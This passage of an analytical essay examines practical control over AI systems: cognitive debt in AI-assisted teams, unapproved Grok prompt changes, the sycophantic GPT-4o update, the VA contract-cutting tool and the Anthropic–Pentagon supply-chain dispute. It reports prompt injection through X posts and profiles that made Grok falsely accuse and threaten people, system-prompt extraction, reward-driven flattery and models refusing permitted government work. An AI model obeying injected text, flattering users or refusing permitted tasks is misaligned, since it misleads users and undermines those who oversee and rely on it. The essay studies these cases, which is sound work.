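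A single short method is a poor substitute for a large system, where several participants expected the gap to be wider. The AI, Qwen3-32B, was also weak by late 2026 standards. The researchers ran this open model on their own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off, and in their trials it failed the grading task on all ten first attempts. Participants who had to correct it probably learned something by doing so. With a stronger model they might have accepted the first answer and learned less, although Oertel and colleagues point out that better code might also match people's expectations and so be easier to follow. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

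These results count against the strongest version of Wheeler's argument. People who had produced code with AI were much closer to authors than to strangers in how quickly they found errors, so having one's name on generated code was still good evidence of some understanding. In an unplanned analysis, participants found errors more slowly if more of their final code came straight from the model, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. A company might improve its evidence of understanding by logging both. Wheeler could fairly reply that chat logs are new evidence, since an ordinary version history doesn't include them.

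Oertel and colleagues summarise several other small experiments from 2026, whose results do not all agree. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those who had help from AI scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had let it write the code. Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 participants, found no major difference in comprehension between people who used AI and people who didn't, but those who let the AI take the lead struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere. Qiao and colleagues gave 15 people an existing codebase to work on. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, improved their performance but not their comprehension, and those who most often checked their work understood more. Experiments with 15 or 21 participants can easily miss a moderate effect, so these two are weak evidence that AI does no harm to comprehension.

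In the study closest to current practice, Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build websites. Students who used a coding agent scored substantially lower than those who used a chatbot when asked to recall their own code and explain its purpose. A chatbot user has to ask for each piece of code and put it in place, while an agent edits the files itself. Engineers at the large AI companies now mostly work with agents, so the half-minute penalty in the chat experiment may underestimate the effect on them.

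### Cognitive debt in a team

By the eighth week of a university entrepreneurship course, one team of students could no longer make simple changes to their software without breaking something else. They blamed messy code, but when their teacher, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, went through the problem with them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

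*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) calls this loss of shared understanding cognitive debt. Programmers already used the term technical debt for the later work that shortcuts in the code create. AI may well reduce technical debt by tidying code and writing tests, while cognitive debt grows because the team never had to think the design through. Storey adds intent debt, the lack of any record of what the system is for and why the team built it that way. Intent debt makes cognitive debt harder to reduce, since newcomers have nothing to reconstruct the reasons from.

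Nobody on a large project has ever understood all of it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what present or future work requires them to understand. By this definition, a throwaway prototype that nobody understands carries almost no debt, but a payment system that nobody understands would carry a serious one. Gaps in one person's knowledge do no harm while a colleague can fill them. Storey lists a low bus factor (dependence on the knowledge of very few people) among the signs of cognitive debt, along with reluctance to change the system, surprising results from small changes, and a team that has lost track of who knows what.

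AI can also concentrate knowledge without making anyone less competent. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering, 18 of whom used such agents in their daily work. One said that he and his colleagues sometimes no longer needed to collaborate because AI could help each of them with the whole job. Another trained the model, built the agent around it and wrote both the user interface and the server software. That person may understand the product very well, but when four specialists shared such a job, they had to explain their parts to each other, and if one left, the others still understood some of the product.

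The same interviews revealed a problem particular to products built on someone else's model. When the supplier updates the model, the product may behave differently even though the team has changed none of its code or prompts. The engineers' knowledge of their product is then partly out of date, but the bus factor stays the same because nobody has left and no file has changed.

Most evidence on cognitive debt at team level is anecdotal. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, 58 of them articles by practitioners. One article described how a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when no one understands the system. Another reported that work falls increasingly to the few people who know the system in depth. The reviewers found many of these accounts by searching for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", so teams without the problem had little chance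 of appearing. They did not try to estimate how common the problem is. Storey, who co-wrote the review, had earlier popularised the term in a post, and the number of articles peaked the month after it. The accounts help explain how the problem might arise, but they cannot establish that AI has made it more common.

### AI as a substitute for the missing expert

An organisation has less need for an engineer who remembers how a system works if an AI can figure it out on request. In Naur's compiler example, a model that could search all the documents and code in minutes might well have pointed group B to the facilities it overlooked. Unlike a manual, a model can also answer follow-up questions, try a change and run the tests.

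OpenAI staff already seem to ask human experts for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them to spend the time improving its systems. Posts in one of the main channels for technical questions also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that replaced it. The company's staff attribute the declines to agents that are good at troubleshooting. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, and within about two hours Claude had found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The company estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

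These are the developers' own accounts of their own products, and in both companies the people who built the systems were presumably still around. They do show that staff can solve some problems without finding the right colleague first. If a newcomer can do the same after that colleague has left, the organisation keeps practical control even though no human carries the theory in their head. (It may also find the colleague easier to dismiss.)

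An engineer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues compared distrust of AI-written code with early distrust of compilers. Programmers once wanted to check the machine code that compilers produced, but most eventually stopped. The comparison is partly fair, since hardly anyone now thinks it dangerous that web developers can't read machine code. But a compiler follows the fixed rules of a programming language, so a programmer can predict what the compiled program will do by reading the source code. A request in English leaves details unspecified, and a model fills them in with assumptions that the engineer may never notice.

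AI also cannot retrieve a reason that nobody wrote down. Another of the engineers said that he sometimes has to ask a developer why a piece of code is the way it is, and "the model has no way to ask". If the developer has left, the model may give a plausible but false reason. Storey warns against using AI to write the explanations as well as the code, because a team may then seem to understand the system when it doesn't. Tavantzis and colleagues found practitioners who instead use AI to quiz engineers on generated code and block a change until the engineers can explain it.

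Teams can prepare by writing down past pitfalls, design constraints and project conventions in a form that an agent can use. In a survey by Lyu and colleagues of 80 people who build such agents, 84% rated this practice effective. Some teams treat the code as disposable and keep the specifications and tests from which an agent could rebuild it. Someone must still know whether those specifications are complete. Agents also need direction from people who can tell when they are going wrong. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

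### How to find out which effect is larger

The experiments above tested individuals on their own work or on an unfamiliar library or codebase. To find out whether AI leaves an organisation more or less dependent on a few engineers, researchers would have to see what happens when those engineers are absent.

Researchers could take several systems that have been in use for at least six months, some written mostly by hand and some mostly by agents, and plant a fault in each or ask for a substantial change. They would randomly assign each job to an engineer who had built the system or to a newcomer, with or without AI, and record how long it took and whether anything else broke. If newcomers with AI did nearly as well as the original engineers, AI would be making up for lost know-how. If the original engineers did no better than newcomers on the agent-written systems, even when neither group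 used AI, Wheeler would be right that having built such a system no longer indicates understanding it.

Wheeler instead proposes testing whether the bus factor or a direct measure of comprehension better predicts how well teams handle unfamiliar incidents. Wheeler thinks this test would have to wait for an instrument that can measure comprehension across a whole team and system, but a rough version seems possible already. One practitioner in the October review suggests picking AI-written files that change often and checking whether two engineers can explain each one. People can bluff an explanation, so it would be better to have them predict what the system will do with an unusual input and then run it to check.

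Engineers may be hard to recruit for the half of the experiment done without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried in 2026 to repeat an earlier trial of how much AI speeds up programming. According to Wheeler, METR could not get a reliable estimate, mainly because developers increasingly refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

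## When one person's instructions change the system: Grok and the Veterans Affairs contract tool

Anyone with the right account can change an AI system, even without the understanding needed to change it well. A careless or partisan line in a system prompt reaches as many people as a careful one.

Two Dutch scholars of public administration, Bovens and Zouridis (2002), described this kind of power long before chatbots. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* traces how decisions about student grants in the Netherlands were automated. Officials once had wide discretion over each application. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. From the mid-1960s, computers gradually took over the work. By the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposal, and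 after a new law in 1986 decisions were made automatically unless a student objected. Speeding fines were also automated. A camera recorded the car, a computer sent the fine, and prosecutors could no longer reduce it on the grounds that a road sign had been missing.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that the officials' discretion, their freedom to choose how to apply a rule, passed to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts. These people had to settle what each vague term in the law meant before a computer could apply it. Their reading of the law affected every student, rather than just one, as an official's whim had. Designers could also get the law wrong, and an administrative court rejected the way they had translated the rules on travel expenses into software.

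The argument covers only large agencies that decide thousands of individual cases under a legal framework. A chatbot on a social network is well outside that scope, but the people who configure one also make decisions once for all its users, usually out of sight.

### Two unapproved changes to Grok

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee who thought the change would help had made it without asking anyone at the company to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had not been involved at any point. xAI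 reversed the change once people pointed it out.

Babuschkin thought the episode showed that "the system is working as it should", because xAI deliberately let users see Grok's prompt. Outsiders did catch the change, but it was easy to catch because it named the company's owner and people were already asking Grok who spread misinformation. They would probably have taken much longer to notice an instruction about a little-known drug or a local election. Until someone noticed, one employee's opinion about which sources to trust was Grok's policy for all its users. A two-person approval rule, which requires a second authorised person to accept each change, would at least have made the employee ask for approval first.

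The next unapproved change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 and affected the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. People who asked it about topics such as business software got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement posted the next day and reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorised modification to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had reversed the change.

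xAI did not name anyone, publish the wording in its statement or explain how the person had avoided the review. It promised to stop "employees" from changing the prompt without review, which implies that an employee did it, but the statement leaves open whether one person acted alone and whether anyone gave the order. Much of the public story came from Grok itself. Its replies to users blamed "some rogue employee", and when a Rolling Stone writer asked whether that was Musk, Grok answered that Musk would not need to sneak around. Those replies are not evidence. Nothing suggests that the chatbot could see xAI's access records, and it could have put the story together from what people were posting. Some people suspected Musk because he had promoted similar claims about South Africa, but that does not establish who made the change either.

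According to the two explanations, an employee could change the live prompt in February without asking anybody, while by May there was a review that somebody avoided. xAI may have introduced the review in between, or it may already have had one that people could ignore. In both months, whoever could write to the live prompt had practical control, regardless of the company's rules.

xAI made three promises after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could read and comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok around the clock and respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

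### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Four days later, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI had changed the system prompt to make Grok assume that media viewpoints were biased. The prompt also encouraged politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Within days of Musk's announcement, Grok was praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and repeating antisemitic tropes. xAI temporarily shut the bot down.

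Lawler reports in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* that the company blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs earlier and affects what the bot receives. So this time the trouble came from the company's own update, not from an employee who had evaded the rules.

It is less clear which instruction did the damage. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed at first that it was the two lines about the media and political incorrectness. An explanation posted in Grok's name then blamed different wording, including the line "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another programmer, Ian Bicking, doubted that a prompt could be the whole cause, since similar edits do not turn other companies' models into Nazis. His doubt is reasonable, because a prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model's training has made possible. The people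 who trained Grok may therefore bear more of the responsibility than whoever wrote the line. xAI could have tested this by removing the suspect lines one at a time, as Anthropic later did when its coding assistant got worse, and by trying them on another company's model.

In another case that month, the owner's opinions shaped Grok's answers even though, as far as is known, nobody had told the model to consult them. Fortune's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4* (2025) noted that xAI had released the new model without a safety report. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI responded by adding another line to the prompt, requiring answers to come from independent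 analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. A reviewer who read every earlier change to the prompt might never have found this problem, because no line in the prompt had caused it.

Sixteen members of Congress from both parties wrote to Musk on 21 July (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). They said Grok had repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour. They asked for written answers by 11 August on what testing xAI did before updates, whether it had followed a different process in May and July, and which checks it had introduced since promising that nobody could change the prompt without review.

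The letter is weak on one point, the members' claim that xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" for a further incident in May, when Grok expressed scepticism that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. xAI's statement of 15 May, as VentureBeat reprinted it, does not mention the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported on 19 May that the company had not clarified whether Grok's answer was related to the unauthorised change.

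### What became of xAI's promises

xAI did begin to publish its prompts in May 2025, but the collection was incomplete within two months. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people, which the July explanation had blamed, appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He concluded that staff were copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and recommended that xAI make the copying automatic. Gruber (2025) pointed out that publication had been the company's main argument for trusting it after May. A reader who had checked every published change that July would therefore have missed the one that xAI itself considered important.

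For some months after that, the company seems to have tried to keep its promise. On 15 July it put the corrections to Grok 4's prompt on GitHub and announced them. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that xAI was still regularly releasing prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X. Of the other seven companies it examined, only Anthropic did something similar. The rest published no system prompts for their leading models.

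xAI then appears to have stopped publishing the prompts. In about May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub, listed the collection as inactive, with its last change six months earlier. It would be surprising if nobody at xAI had altered Grok's instructions in all that time, since the product had needed several corrections in a single month. That spring, Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI company that published the prompts of its chat products.

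In July 2026 xAI published the prompts and all the code of another product, a coding tool called Grok Build, after users discovered that it could upload whole folders from their computers to the company's servers. One user reported losing control of passwords, documents and family photos. As in May 2025, the company responded to a scandal by publishing more. In November, Dent (2026) reported in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* that a flaw in Grok Build had let sensitive data leak from thousands of users, including the company itself. The company now belongs to SpaceX and is called SpaceXSI.

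The promises of mandatory review and constant monitoring are much harder to assess, because xAI gave outsiders no way to check them. The July posts are some evidence about the monitoring, since a team watching around the clock should have noticed Grok repeating one neo-Nazi trope a hundred times in an hour. Either the team was not yet at work or it was too slow. The posts are little evidence about the review, because reviewers may have read the new lines and approved them.

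Later evidence about xAI's practices is unfavourable but indirect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave the company an F in July, moved it from fourth place to seventh, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that xAI's AI-written encyclopedia had dropped a different kind of review without announcing it.

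*Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (Reuters, 2026) covers a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now runs a think tank on AI safety. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) covers his testimony to New York City Council that the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. Kim is in a legal dispute with the company, and in his testimony he was mainly worried about Grok helping people make bombs and biological weapons. None of this settles whether an xAI employee could still change the live prompt alone in late 2026.

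Even if xAI had kept all three promises, people outside the company could still have changed what Grok said. Grok searches posts on X when it answers, and text in those posts can work as an instruction. In February 2025 one user posted an instruction with a made-up keyword, and anyone who then typed that keyword to Grok got a haiku about the user's favourite AI product. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) describes a more serious case from August 2026, when users used the text of their profiles to make Grok falsely accuse Musk and call for his assassination. In both cases, the users had no accounts at xAI and needed no one's approval.

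### An update that passed its review

OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which it withdrew in April 2025, is a useful comparison because it went through the company's normal review process. OpenAI launched it because test results were good, despite a few testers' doubts.

OpenAI traced the fault to training. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, so training favoured answers that users had liked, and people often like agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

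The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from those the company wanted for it. But no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users and did not cover flattery. Additional approvers would have seen the same favourable results.

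Afterwards, OpenAI mostly changed what reviewers look for and what can stop a launch. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release, based on testers' judgment even when metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

Publishing the prompts would not have exposed this fault. OpenAI said the main causes were in the reward signals, which users cannot see. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt during the episode and again after the rollback, and compared the two versions to look for the cause. Some of the differences may have come from staff's emergency edit to the prompt on the Sunday night.

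Bovens and Zouridis's argument only partly fits this case. Somebody at OpenAI decided how much each reward signal should count, which is a way of turning written policy into a working system, much as Dutch designers did with the law on grants. But the Dutch designers got the rule they had programmed, even when a court disagreed with it. No one at OpenAI chose flattery, and the preferences of a great many users helped produce it. This failure is evidence that a company can have plenty of practical control over a model and still not foresee what a change will do. It does not support the idea that one person had too much power.

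### Two days to write a tool for 76,000 contracts

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for veterans and buys much of what they need from private companies. In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The VA had about 76,000 contracts, so its staff would have had to review more than 2,500 a day.

On 17 March Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, started work at the VA for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Musk then ran. Lavingia had worked in software for nearly 15 years and had founded a small e-commerce company, but he had no background in government or health care and no formal training in AI. By the end of his second day he had used AI to help him write the first version of a program to find contracts the VA could do without, which he labelled "munchable". The investigative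 newsroom ProPublica later obtained the code and its results and showed them to half a dozen specialists in AI and government purchasing, who all considered the code flawed.

The program first gave an OpenAI model the opening 10,000 characters of a contract and asked for details such as the contract number and total value. It then gave the model the same text and asked whether the contract was munchable. Newer models could have read more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for. The opening pages of a contract contain little more than a summary, so the model often had to classify a service without a full description of it.

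ProPublica found that the first pass had valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so the program had overstated their value nearly a thousandfold. In some cases the model had picked up an irrelevant number from the page or read an outdated version of the contract. Lavingia did not need a language model for this step, because the correct values were in a public database of government spending.

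The second pass depended on phrases that the prompt did not define clearly. Lavingia's prompt said to spare "direct patient care", and the model labelled contracts for internet service munchable because they were several steps removed from a patient. It also gave that label to a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The first pass had found no details of that contract, and without them the model classified it as administrative support. More than 500 contracts went on the list because the model classed the work as something VA staff could easily do themselves. The department had a hiring freeze and hoped to shed about 80,000 people.

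Bovens and Zouridis's account fits this case only in part. As in their account, an agency had thousands of cases to decide, and a designer's choice of words affected all of them in place of the judgment of staff who knew the contracts. But a conventional program can't run on an undefined phrase. The Dutch designers had to decide exactly what counted as parental income, and anyone with access to the software could have looked up their definition. Lavingia could leave "direct patient care" largely undefined, and the model interpreted it separately for each contract, so no person exercised some of the discretion that staff had lost. The Dutch scholars feared that software would be too rigid to take account of special circumstances, whereas the VA tool had the opposite fault of guessing at circumstances it had no information about.

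Lavingia wrote the tool's prompt, but other people also shaped it and pushed him to find more contracts to cut. He said that one part of the prompt came from analysis he and other DOGE staff had done, and that someone had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification in the prompt that dealt with past errors was about contracts the model had failed to flag.

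### Did people really decide?

Lavingia said in his defence that he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, that they corrected the wrong values, and that the VA terminated no contract "without human review". He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA's press secretary said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times.

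Many people inside the department told ProPublica that the process was so opaque that they could not tell who made the final decision to end a contract. A senior official may still have examined every case without the staff who relied on the contract knowing who it was. Employees also said they had only a few hours to defend a service, and an internal email limited their justification to one sentence of at most 255 characters. Those complaints date from before Lavingia arrived, so they are evidence of how DOGE and the VA handled cuts in general, not of what happened to his list.

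The published figures do not show how much the tool affected cancellations. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total. If the list drew on all 76,000 contracts and the department had ignored it, about 16 of the cancelled contracts would have been on it by chance. ProPublica confirmed that at least two dozen flagged contracts had been cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The real number could be far higher, but the confirmed cases are too few to show that being on the list made a contract much more likely to be cancelled.

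Research on earlier software gives some reason to doubt that the reviewers were independent. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson of computer systems that help officials apply the law. Decisions improved when the system covered the whole problem, but most of the errors came where it covered only part, because officials relied on it too heavily. A tool that reads only the start of a contract covers only part of the problem. The VA could address this doubt by disclosing how many flagged contracts its reviewers decided to keep, and why. Lavingia's tool did little more than sort a long list if they kept nearly all of them, but if they kept very few, the officials were in much the same position as the Dutch ones who pressed a button in the early 1980s.

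Bovens and Zouridis proposed, among other remedies, letting citizens read the rules inside an agency's software. Lavingia did something close to this in late March, when he put the script on GitHub, by his account with Musk's approval. Contractors wrote to ask him whether their work was at risk or why they had lost it. ProPublica's reporters still needed a source inside the department to get the script's results, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. Senate Democrats then called for a federal investigation.

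DOGE dismissed Lavingia in May, after he talked to a magazine about his work, and the VA would not say whether it would keep using his tool. A successor could not have relied on him to explain all of it. When ProPublica asked why one list of instructions in the prompt began at number 2, he did not know, but guessed that he had disagreed with a colleague about number 1.

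## Who controls a system after a supplier delivers it to a government

Sahil Lavingia wrote the Veterans Affairs tool as a government employee, but it relied on a language model from OpenAI. Agencies usually buy their models rather than train them, so engineers outside the government may have some of the practical control over its AI systems. How much control they keep after delivery depends mainly on whose computers the model runs on.

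### Three ways to supply a model

Suppose a tax office wants an AI assistant to draft letters. The simplest choice is a service that the supplier runs. The office sends its requests to the supplier's computers, where the supplier's engineers can edit the system prompt, tighten a filter, switch to a newer model or close the account. The contract may require notice of such changes, but if the supplier gave none, the office might find out only when the letters started to read differently.

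The supplier could instead hand the model to a contractor, which installs it on the office's own network or in a secure cloud. The contractor's engineers then have accounts on the system, but the supplier's engineers don't unless someone gives them accounts too.

Finally, the office could hold the weights itself and run the model with its own staff. No outsider could then change the model or switch it off.

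| | Service the supplier runs | Model hosted by a contractor | Weights the agency holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live access | The supplier's engineers | The contractor's engineers, and any agency staff with accounts | Agency staff only |
| Updates | The supplier decides when | The supplier trains new versions; the agency or contractor decides whether to install them | The agency decides, and can keep an old version indefinitely |
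| Choices fixed in training | The supplier's | The supplier's | The supplier's, unless the agency retrains the model |
| Know-how for repair | Mostly with the supplier | Split between supplier and contractor | The agency needs its own experts |

An agency that holds a model's weights is free to change the model however it likes, but having the weights doesn't give it the skill to do so. If the model refuses to draft a letter about tax fraud, the agency can reword the prompt, or retrain the model if it employs someone who can do that without damaging the model's other behavior. Even OpenAI needed months to find out why models it had trained itself kept mentioning goblins.

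### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The most detailed public evidence on a supplier's access comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025 on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

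That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive refused to go further and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider. The next day, 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts it out of defence contracts.

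Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, made the technical argument for the label in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or alter its behaviour, in the middle of military operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in one operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports linking this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

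Anthropic replied with declarations by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They say that once the company delivers a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, its staff cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The model does not change by itself, so to change its behaviour Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before it replaces the old one.

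Anthropic took the same position before the appeals court in April. The Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* describes a 96-page filing, and Axios' *Anthropic* reports the company's argument that it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model.

A supplier accused of having a kill switch would deny it whether or not it had one, so the government's response is better evidence. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he omitted that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The Pentagon and its contractors ran the computers and were auditing Anthropic's software for intrusions. They had good reason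 to produce evidence of a hidden connection if they found one, but they produced none.

This evidence covers only Claude on the Pentagon's systems. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect what Anthropic considers harmful activity as it happens, and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a commercial model that refused some staff prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

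The declarations also don't establish that the Pentagon's own employees had practical control. Someone at a contractor or cloud provider could presumably stop Claude or change its system prompt, but the number of people who could do so isn't in the public court papers.

### Updates and training

With the kill switch gone, the government argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, a new model with a hidden harmful change. The supplier does still control training and updates. Pentagon officials can reject a new version of Claude, but they would have to find any hidden change by testing.

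The testers give each new model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The government offered no evidence that they were inadequate, so the judge had little reason to doubt them, but that does not show that they would catch a change somebody wanted to hide. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests had missed accidental faults in GPT-4o and Claude Code that nobody was trying to hide.

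The worry applies to every supplier, though. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust this particular company.

### What the judges made of it

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the company "undisputedly lacks" access to deployed models and that Michael's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of the technology. The Pentagon controlled when it would install future models. The law in the case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as covering secret acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling did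 not bar the Pentagon from choosing another supplier.

Lin accepted the technical facts because the government did not contest them. She did not inspect any system, and her finding would be of little help to an agency with a different supplier or setup.

Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under that law. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes a much broader definition of supply chain risk, which covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government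 users requested.

Katsas answered the point about the kill switch by arguing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". He had pressed this in May, at the hearing covered in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. He said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later, because everyone knew the Pentagon would need the later one. He seems right about practical control, since an agency can safely decline one update, but its model will soon be obsolete if it declines them all.

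Rao was also concerned at the hearing that the model was "unpredictable", and he called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority opinion likewise warned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But unpredictability is a different problem from control. If Claude refused an order because of a side effect of its training, nobody at Anthropic would have decided that it should, and nobody there could reverse the refusal in time. Replacing Anthropic with another company would not remove this risk, since other companies' models can also refuse unexpectedly.

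According to Bot Mutiny, the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what the company does, not why it does it.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate". The law lists it beside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

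The two courts therefore disagreed much less about the technology than the results suggest. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Both rulings are compatible with a supplier whose staff cannot access or alter a deployed model but decide a great deal about the next one.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the request was still undecided on 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the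 executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Washington designation stands in the meantime. In the other case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### When the customer vouches for the supplier: Horizon

Unlike the customer in the Pentagon case, which accused its supplier of having access to the system, Britain's Post Office spent years denying that its supplier had access, even though it did.

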